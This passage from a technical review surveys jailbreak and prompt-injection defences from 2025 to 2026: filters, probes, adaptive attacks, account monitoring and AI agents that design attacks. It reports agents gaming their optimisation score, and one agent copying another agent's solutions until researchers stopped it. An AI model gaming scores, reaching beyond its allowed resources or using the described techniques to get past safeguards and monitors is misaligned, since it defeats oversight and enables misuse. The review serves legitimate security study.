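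For the prototype, the researchers also had a model invent attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and training on these improved the filter. They left this material out of the next version because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics and blurred the distinction the filter had to learn. They kept the known jailbreak styles from the third step.

### What the first filters stopped

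Anthropic tested the prototype in a bounty programme with HackerOne, a company that organises paid security testing. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports showed more than six answers at that level, and Anthropic paid out a total of $95,000.

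The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The most successful participants mainly exploited the automatic grader. Some reworded the questions until they sounded nearly harmless, while others got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter was triggered.

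Sharma and colleagues then rebuilt the classifiers on a smaller model, gave them a much longer list of permitted topics and limited them to chemical weapons. Of 10,000 generated attacks, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added. With the classifiers, an attacker picking from these attacks at random would need about 20 times as many queries per success. The attacks included techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the classifiers could also block techniques they had not been trained on.

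The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of conversations in ordinary traffic, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled, a difference that could be due to chance. They had a larger effect on harmless chemistry questions from real users, blocking an extra 3.4%. Their false-positive rate was 26% on a set of very difficult chemistry questions and 1.5% on an easier set. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes but would have cost more to run, and the small ones already added 23.7% to computing costs.

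Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much a partial answer would help an attacker. They imagined a project with many steps, all of which must succeed. With full answers from an unguarded model, the attacker completes each step 95% of the time. Against the prototype, they assumed that she gets a full answer 60% of the time and otherwise one with half the detail, which gives her a 50% chance of completing the step. Her average chance per step is then

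0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

Over 50 steps, the chance of success is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) without the filter and about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰) with it.

This gap depends on the attacker getting only one try at each step. If she gets a second, independent try whenever a step fails, her chance of success is 88% without the filter and 7% with it. The filter then makes success about 13 times less likely, rather than about 36,000 times. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration and acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking further questions.

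### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break the newer system, which again protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight questions and $20,000 to the first person to do so with a universal jailbreak.

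Nobody succeeded in the first five days. Four entrants then got past all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's method borderline because the method needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer to the last one. Successful participants used ciphers, role play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and instructions hidden in other text. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

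The numbers are too small to show that the newer filter is weaker than the prototype, which had survived longer testing without a universal jailbreak. If participants in the first programme had found universal jailbreaks at the later rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would still have had a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Differences in the questions and grading also make the comparison difficult.

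The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants when an answer contained enough detail, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions, but most participants ran it again, and Anthropic estimated that fixing the grader's errors would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes. Anthropic also did not update the classifiers during the week, although in ordinary service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and used what it learned to retrain them.

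The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. His objection is reasonable for projects in which a single answer supplies the missing step. In its later tests, Anthropic also counted attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered.

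### A cheaper second generation

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a series of replacements for the separate input and output classifiers. Their exchange classifier, which judges question and answer together, made jailbreaks harder to find but cost 50% more than the older pair. Most of the rest of their work aimed to get the same protection for less money.

The next design used two stages. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. The small classifier never blocked exchanges itself, so it could raise many false alarms without annoying users. This arrangement and more efficient software made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier alone.

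In the final design, a linear probe replaced the small classifier. A probe reads the activations that the chatbot computes anyway as it writes. If *ψ*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

*σ*(*W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*),

where training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

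Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is awkward, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful answer begins with a harmless paragraph, ordinary training teaches the probe to suspect that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They first averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not dominate, and then weighted the error at token *t* by

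*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z̄*ᵤ/*τ*),

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all the tokens *u* in the exchange, and *τ* controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The harmless paragraph then has little influence on training. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still counts heavily.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them works well because their mistakes tend to overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

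| System | Relative computing cost of the safeguards | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

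The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the original safeguards added 23.7% to computing costs, cutting that overhead to 3.5% of its original size leaves 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic gives for the new system.

The improvement in false positives is smaller than the 87% reduction Anthropic reports, which compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original paper. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of production queries. Compared with that version, the final system reduced refusals by about a third. Both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

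The final system also had the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, though one find in 198,000 queries is weak evidence. At the oldest system's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 finds on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together provide stronger evidence, with eight finds in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest system's rate. Anthropic had also raised the top reward to $35,000 and given participants sample questions with grading criteria for the last two campaigns, which should have made finds more likely.

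Universal jailbreaks became rarer too. Participants found four in the oldest system and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one in the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none in the last two designs. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-classifier version, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. A later automated attack also succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers.

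### Changing the model itself

A filter doesn't change how the chatbot itself behaves. Developers can also train the model to resist attacks, and three approaches do more than block a reported prompt.

Adversarial training runs attacks against a model and teaches it to refuse them, often repeating the search for attacks as the model improves. Unlike patching, which relies on someone reporting an attack, it also covers attacks the developer finds before release. It works best against attacks like those in training, as Mazeika and colleagues found when they trained a model against GCG. In early experiments at Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned models on successful attacks and found that what the models learned did not transfer reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code, which was one reason they turned to classifiers.

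Circuit breakers are a training method that disrupts the internal activations associated with harmful answers, so that the model cannot easily continue one even after it has begun. Because the method does not rely on recognising something in the attacker's prompt, as a patch does, it can interrupt an answer to a prompt that nobody has seen before. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) compared the activations of models trained with and without the method and found the intended change, including on answers that the researchers had started in harmful words. A probe could detect the same change and stop the answer. The paper also found that the choice of training examples affects which harmful requests trigger the mechanism, so coverage still depends on what the developer thought to include.

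The original claims for circuit breakers were probably too strong. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, achieved a 100% success rate against the protected models by altering the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Outsiders cannot do this to a commercial chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of the cost of attacking one. But it shows that the models could still produce harmful answers, which other attacks might also elicit.

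Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, applies to models that reason before they answer. Developers teach the model the text of its safety rules and train it to work out how they apply to each request. A model that reasons well can recognise that a request breaks a rule and refuse it, even if the request uses a trick that was not in the training examples. This resembles Anthropic's use of a written constitution, except that the chatbot itself has to apply the rules. Longer reasoning makes answers slower and more expensive, and the training may not remove all of a model's earlier tendencies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model from which developers trained them.

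Updating any of these defences means retraining the chatbot and checking that it still works well on everything else. A company can retrain a separate classifier without changing the chatbot, which makes it easier to respond quickly to a new attack. Sharma and colleagues recommend using their classifiers alongside rapid response, because they expect continued testing to uncover more weaknesses.

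## 2025 to early 2026: defences retested by attackers who adapt

A defence usually looks stronger than it is when its developer tests it on a fixed list of old attacks, because real attackers try something else when an attack fails. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities retested twelve published defences with attackers who adapted, and got past all of them. Yet the British government's testers found that some chatbots took far longer to jailbreak than before. Both findings can be true, because a defence can have a weakness that takes a long time to find.

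### Why a fixed list flatters a defence

Suppose attackers know ten techniques, and a new filter always blocks nine of them but blocks the tenth only half the time. The developer tests it on 1,000 old prompts, of which only ten use the tenth technique, because it is new. About five prompts succeed, so the measured success rate is 0.5%, or one success per 200 tries. An attacker who picks a technique at random for each try needs 20 tries on average for her first success. After that she uses only the tenth technique and averages one success per two tries.

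The developer may also have trained the defence on attacks much like those in the test. In most of machine learning, a system that overfits its training examples is still somewhat useful on similar cases, but an attacker deliberately looks for attacks unlike those examples.

### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested two defences against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads while it works for a user. Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are filters, and two run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

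The researchers chose from four kinds of attack, using those they thought most likely to work on each defence. One was a gradient search like GCG. Another used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model on its own successes. The third was an evolutionary search that kept a varied pool of promising attacks and had a language model rewrite them. The fourth was a public competition in which people attacked some of the defences.

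Seven of the defences can be added to an existing model and tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles messages, office documents and travel bookings. The table compares the benchmark's own fixed attack with the evolutionary search, which could make up to 800 queries per case. The median excludes failed searches.

| Defence added to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success rate of fixed attack | Success rate of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
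|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

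MELON and PIGuard look perfect when tested only against the fixed attack. PIGuard did make the adaptive search harder, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have scored a perfect 0% attack success rate, whether or not it helped. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases on the same undefended model.

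The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had an attack success rate of 2% according to its developers, but the search reached 96%. Attacks on StruQ, another training method, succeeded in every case. Data Sentinel, which runs a secret check, had missed almost no attacks in its original test, but the new attacker could redirect the model about as well as if it had no defence.

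Of the two jailbreak defences, RPO, which adds a protective prompt, failed on 98% of the HarmBench requests, and circuit breakers failed on all of them. This attack used ordinary text, unlike Schwinn's 2024 attack on circuit breakers, so it is closer to what an outsider can do. However, it also used the probabilities that the model assigned to words, which users of commercial chatbots usually can't see. Similarly, the search against filters used each filter's confidence score, whereas a real attacker would often learn only whether the filter had blocked the request.

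Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge does not explain the results. But most of the filters they tested were small classifiers, much simpler than those Anthropic and OpenAI use to block weapons requests. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked rather than how hard it was to break.

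### People against programs

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They and the evolutionary search both attacked 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded against each combination, while the search succeeded against 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each case and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. A program can therefore compete with a fairly good individual, but a company that tests only with programs will miss weaknesses that a crowd would find.

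The competition also recorded the share of submissions that worked, which indicates how many attempts an attacker needs, not just whether a defence can be broken. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, MELON cut that share from 11.1% to 0.4%, so a success took about 250 submissions instead of nine. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, Spotlighting was associated with a higher success rate, 43.7% compared with 28.8% without it. Entrants differed in skill and earned more points for shorter attacks, so these rates are rough. MELON's effect also varied, and it made no clear difference on one version of GPT-5. Still, a defence considered broken may make attackers do far more work on some models.

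### Expert hours to a jailbreak

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

But jailbreaking took longer. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier system with a publicly known attack, but more than seven hours to jailbreak the later one, which required a new attack. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, the cost rose from $33 to at least $1,400. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

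Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and Davies, who leads this work, calls expert time a rough metric. Some of the difference probably comes from whether a public attack happened to work. A company that blocks one well-known attack could turn a ten-minute job into a much longer one without fixing much else.

The improvement was also uneven. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get past the defences against biological misuse but ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

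More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the difference between systems to how much effort companies put into their defences. Models that anyone can download remain especially hard to protect, because users can remove the filters and retrain the model not to refuse.

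### What the February 2026 search cost

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The search used 660,000 queries costing about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and 800,000 queries costing about $210 against OpenAI's.

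Those prices cover the queries but not the work of developing the method. The institute spent months on that, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with the institute's help. If that researcher costs $4,000 a week and takes four weeks, the first jailbreak costs $16,330. A second target adds a few hundred dollars if the program works on it without changes. The institute withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method, which keeps the initial cost high for other people.

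In the OpenAI test, the institute also used accounts exempt from bans. It acknowledges that OpenAI would probably have banned ordinary accounts after repeated blocks. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, so their failure against government specialists does not mean that they fail against those attackers. Both companies have since developed countermeasures to this method.

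### Catching a search by its blocked attempts

A filter that judges each query separately gives an attacker a new chance with every query. But a search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries produces many blocked attempts, which account-level monitoring can detect. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across queries, because improving the classifier alone may not stop this kind of search.

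Suppose a filter blocks half of an attacker's 800,000 queries, and the company bans each account after 50 blocks. The attacker uses up 8,000 accounts. At $5 each, they cost $40,000, or about 190 times the $210 she spends on queries.

Such a rule would rarely affect most customers. If a filter wrongly blocks one harmless query in 2,000, a customer will send 100,000 queries on average before reaching 50 blocks. Chemists would reach the limit much sooner. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of harmless chemistry questions, and at that rate a customer would have 50 blocks after about 1,500 questions. The company would therefore need to review accounts before banning them, or count only the blocks within a short period.

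A company can also group similar queries without knowing which accounts sent them. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that such grouping cut one automated search's success rate from 77% to 0% and another's from 80% to 9%, but attackers who adapted to it still got past it.

### Attackers with many accounts

Attackers can respond to bans by spreading their work over many accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They were collecting training data for their own models rather than looking for jailbreaks, but this poses the same problem for account-level monitoring. The companies bought access from resellers, who replaced accounts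 as Anthropic banned them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the data-collection traffic with other customers' requests.

A well-funded organisation could therefore obtain the 8,000 accounts in the invented example, though most individuals probably could not. A large network also leaves traces. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and technical data attached to the requests. It says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way.

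*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) recommends making disposable accounts harder to obtain, for example with stronger identity or payment checks. If each new account cost $50 instead of $5, the hypothetical search would cost $400,000.

Another approach is to compare conversations across accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who split a hacking task across accounts so that each account's share looks like ordinary programming. Their monitor gives every request a suspicion score and groups similar requests from all users. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reviews the group's requests together.

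In a simulation with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that looked at one conversation at a time. Both wrongly refused something in about 1.5% of harmless conversations, which would affect about 15,000 conversations a day on a service with a million harmless ones daily. A company could not tolerate that many refusals across its whole service, though it might accept that rate for a small set of high-risk requests.

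Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because attackers kept using variations of the same attack after changing accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor helps but does not solve the problem, since an attacker who disguises the work carefully enough can still avoid detection.

Monitoring traffic also has a theoretical limit. Three harmless questions from three accounts may come from three students, or from one attacker who will combine the answers. If the accounts, times and wording are the same in both cases, no analysis of the traffic can distinguish them. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that if attackers can keep opening accounts that the company cannot connect, and can retry after a block, their chance of success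 approaches certainty against any monitor that keeps false positives below a fixed low rate. To do better, the company needs something beyond the traffic, such as reliable proof of identity or a charge for each new account.

### The privacy cost of watching users

These remedies require companies to know more about all their users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. If a service wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of its ten million harmless chats a day and kept each for two years, it would end up holding about 3.65 million private conversations that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

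Many users would object to this. In a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. They were also unwilling to give chatbots access to their emails or search history in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. People might accept more intrusion to prevent a biological attack than they would for a subscription.

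The technical data that expose a network of false accounts can also identify individuals. Anthropic used such data to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Similar records could endanger a dissident or a journalist's source if a government obtained them. Identity checks carry a similar risk, and they also exclude people who lack the right documents. A company can reduce these problems by asking for identification only when an account repeatedly triggers a weapons filter, but an attacker with many accounts may then stay below the threshold on each one.

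### A theorem about prompt filters

For some models, no fast prompt filter can stop every attack. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved this using time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. In the standard version, the sender multiplies two large secret primes to get *n*, picks a random number *r*, and locks the message with

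*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

The sender knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut, so making a puzzle is quick. Solving it is slow because anyone else has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row, and as far as cryptographers know, extra processors do not speed this up.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. It applies to any program that writes harmless prompts and can produce many different ones. For each such program, there is a language model and a second program, about as fast as the first, whose prompts can make the model give harmful answers. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish those prompts from the first program's harmless ones. In effect, the second program hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not.

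The theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also concerns a model built for the proof, which searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and solves them. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before. They cite a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which a thief stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had seemed theoretical. Filters too weak to decode Base64 already have a milder form of the problem.

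Companies can avoid some of the theorem's assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI both use classifiers that look inside the model by reading its activations, and a company can also check the model's answer. Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for output filters, but it applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. That might include a business plan that subtly discriminates against some customers, but would not include plain instructions for making a nerve agent.

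The theorem also doesn't tell us the cost of attacking a real chatbot. It shows that for some models a fast filter cannot reduce the chance of a successful attack to zero, but by the *c*/*p* rule the cost depends on how small that chance is. At 2 cents a try, a success costs $20 billion on average if only one try in a trillion works. Encryption also relies on a successful attack being very unlikely rather than impossible. Anyone could guess a 128-bit key, but at a trillion guesses a second it would take more than five billion billion years on average.

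Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computing, but they do not count it as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Chatbot defences are still much closer to the second case. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates costs from $58 for the weakest of four models to more than $14,000 for the two strongest. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute sees value in making attacks more expensive, because this gives governments and others time to prepare before dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available.

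## December 2025 to spring 2026: AI systems that devise attacks, for both sides

The UK AI Security Institute's February 2026 search cost only a few hundred dollars in queries, but people had spent months devising its method. Around the same time, several teams began using AI systems to devise such methods as well.

Earlier programs searched for attacks using a fixed method that a person had designed. GCG tests hundreds of thousands of suffixes but always picks them by the same rule, and PAIR repeats the same four steps. In the newer systems, an AI agent that can write and run code changes the method itself. It reads the results of the last experiment, guesses why some attacks failed, edits the attack program to test the guess, and keeps the edit if the score improves. People still choose the targets and decide how to score the results.

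### An agent that rewrites the attack program

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) built a system of this kind at Microsoft and described it in *AUTORISE*, published in April. The agent is Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. It may edit only one file, but that file holds the whole attack program, including the prompt templates, the mix of techniques and the rule for choosing which technique to use on which target. The agent cannot change the judges or the test system, which runs each version for five minutes.

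Three models from different companies judge each reply, and an attack succeeds if at least two of them call the reply harmful. The program's score is

*S* = 0.6*r* + 0.1(*d* + *n* + *k* + *m*),

where *r* is the share of attempts that succeed. The other terms reward variety, like the diversity rewards of 2024. They measure how much the prompts differ from one another (*d*), how many are unlike those of the last three rounds (*n*), and what share of harm categories (*k*) and target models (*m*) the attacks have reached. The agent also sees the results for each technique and the judges' reasons.

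Gautam and colleagues checked the judges against 1,100 replies that people had labelled. With the StrongREJECT instructions, on average 66.5% of the replies the judges flagged were harmful, because they often flagged replies that discussed a topic without helping with it. New instructions raised that average to 91.3%, but the share of real jailbreaks the judges caught fell from 90.6% to 86.0%.

To find out whether rewriting the program helps, the researchers ran three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds each. The first could change only numerical settings, and its attacks succeeded 46% of the time in the last 13 rounds. The second could also add prompt templates and reached 64%, while the third had no restrictions and reached 79%. The second and third versions were much closer in their best single rounds, at 83% and 85%. The second soon began to repeat itself, so being able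 to restructure the program seems to have helped mainly by keeping the success rate high.

In the main experiment, the agent attacked four moderately protected models in one run and two better-protected models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, in another. The researchers kept 200 successful prompts from each run and sent them to five models that the agent had not attacked.

| Share of prompts that succeeded | Best older prompt collection, on average | Prompts from the moderate run | Prompts from the harder run |
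|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.0% | 88.0% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41.6% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.6% | 23.0% | 40.5% |
| Grok 4 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | 23.0% | 40.0% | 35.7% |

Much of the moderate run's 17-point lead comes from GPT-4.1 mini, which is closely related to one of the models the agent had practised on. Without GPT-4.1 mini, the agent's prompts average 28.0% and the older collection averages 19.5%. The prompts from the harder run transferred better, averaging 33.8% on the same four models, but more than nine in ten of them failed on GPT-5.2. The same judges chose the prompts and graded the final test, which may have raised the agent's scores a little.

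### What $116 buys

The two runs took about 15.4 hours and cost $115.85 in fees, over half of which went to the judges. Testing the finished prompts on one more model costs $1 to $3. If an attacker pays for the search once and then tries the prompts on *N* further models, the average cost per model is $115.85/*N* plus the $1 to $3 for testing.

| Further models tested | Average cost per model at $1 each | Average cost per model at $3 each |
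|---|---|---|
| 1 | $116.85 | $118.85 |
| 10 | $12.59 | $14.59 |
| 100 | $2.16 | $4.16 |

These prices cover trying the prompts on a model, whether or not they work. On a model as resistant as GPT-5.2, about 17 of the 200 prompts from the harder run would succeed. Each success would cost about $7 if that model were the only further one tested, and 13 to 24 cents if it were one of a hundred. A success may also be hard to repeat. When the researchers sent the prompts from the harder run to GPT-5.4 again, about 29% worked, close to the 30% that Hughes and colleagues found for Best-of-N.

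The average also holds only if the prompts still work when the attacker reaches the hundredth model. Two techniques, a cipher and a long run of harmless examples, produced 97% of the 258 successes in the harder run. A company that blocked both would leave about eight successes. The attacker could then pay for another search (the first cost $74.78), but the agent would have to find a different technique that works. On these two models, the techniques it started with had succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time.

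The two techniques that Gautam and colleagues call the agent's inventions closely resemble earlier ones, and the agent's instructions included hints about strategies for well-protected models. The fees also don't cover the researchers' time building the test system.

### Better algorithms from old parts

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve white-box searches like GCG. They gave an agent more than 30 published search methods with their results and let it write new ones. They tested how well each method could make a model output random strings of ten tokens, so that tricks suited to one kind of request would not raise a method's score.

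For comparison, a standard tuning program adjusted the settings of 25 of the older methods, with 100 trials for each. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the best of those 2,500 trials on its sixth experiment. By version 82, its method's loss (the measure of how far the attacked model is from producing the string) was a tenth of the lowest loss the tuned methods reached.

The paper's first version, from March, tested only Claude. A later update compares four agents and tests their methods on the injection-resistant model Meta-SecAlign-70B, with 50 tasks that were not used in the search.

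| Who designed or tuned the method | Loss on new random strings | Success against Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 92% |
| People, with automatic tuning | 2.45 | 82% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 | – |
| People, without tuning | 4.02 | – |

In the March version, the best older method reached only 56% on the same model. The update's stronger comparison cuts the agents' lead from 44 percentage points to 18, so part of the original gap existed because the older methods had not reached their full strength.

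The agents got these results mostly by recombining published methods. Claude's best method merges two versions of an existing search and borrows a way of scaling gradients from another. Most of the other methods it produced only changed settings. The main new ideas were ways to free a stuck search, and Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They think this may be because their set-up made the agent run a complete attack for every idea, whereas a person would stop halfway to see what was going wrong.

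The agents also cheated. In one run, after about 95 experiments, Claude began searching for random seeds that happened to score well and starting each search from the previous answer, which improved its score but did not help on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the desired string into the prompt. This gave the lowest loss of any method but performed worse against Meta-SecAlign than the tuned older methods. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked up the solutions of a Claude agent working on the same computers, and the researchers had to stop it and go back. Researchers who use an agent to optimise a score need to monitor it and evaluate its results on a test it cannot see.

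An attacker can reuse the algorithm on a new model but has to run the search for a working attack again, with full access to the model's internals. Against the 70-billion-parameter model, each method was allowed 10¹⁸ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second completes that many in 42 minutes, which costs $1.39 at $2 an hour. This makes attacks on downloadable models very cheap, but it doesn't give an outsider a way into a commercial chatbot. Panfilov and colleagues therefore see limited potential for serious misuse, and suggest that nobody should believe a new defence is robust until it has survived an agent of this kind.

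### Reasoning models that persuade

Some attacks need no code. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave written instructions to four reasoning models, which plan in a private scratchpad before they answer. Each then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models about each of 70 harmful requests, for a total of 25,200 messages. Three models, two of which were also targets, rated every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

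The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counts as a success if any attacker got a reply scored 5 from any target at any point. This rule is generous, since each request was tried in 36 conversations. Even in cybercrime, the most successful category, only 7.89% of individual replies scored 5. The results for individual models are more informative.

| Attacker | Requests with a 5 from any target | Target | Requests with a 5 for any attacker |
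|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | GPT-4o | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | o4-mini | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |

Claude 4 Sonnet complied with two of 70 requests. Results for the other models varied widely, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's view that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. All of these models are now several generations old.

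The conversations clearly mattered, because when the researchers put the 70 requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4% of them. Reasoning seems to have mattered too. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it answers, got just four top scores from 900 messages when it played the attacker.

"Autonomous" is a little strong, however, because the attackers mostly kept to persuasive strategies suggested in their instructions. They did not appear able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The attackers had also been through safety training. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds after succeeding, and Qwen3 tended to reveal its plan or start preventing the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

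Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of models gets better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. They also tested a simple defence by adding a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if the conversation had been moving towards harm. When DeepSeek-R1 then attacked using ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages drew a reply with the top harm score. They did not measure how often the reminder spoils harmless conversations, and the attacker had no chance to learn how to get around it.

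### OpenAI attacks its own browser agent

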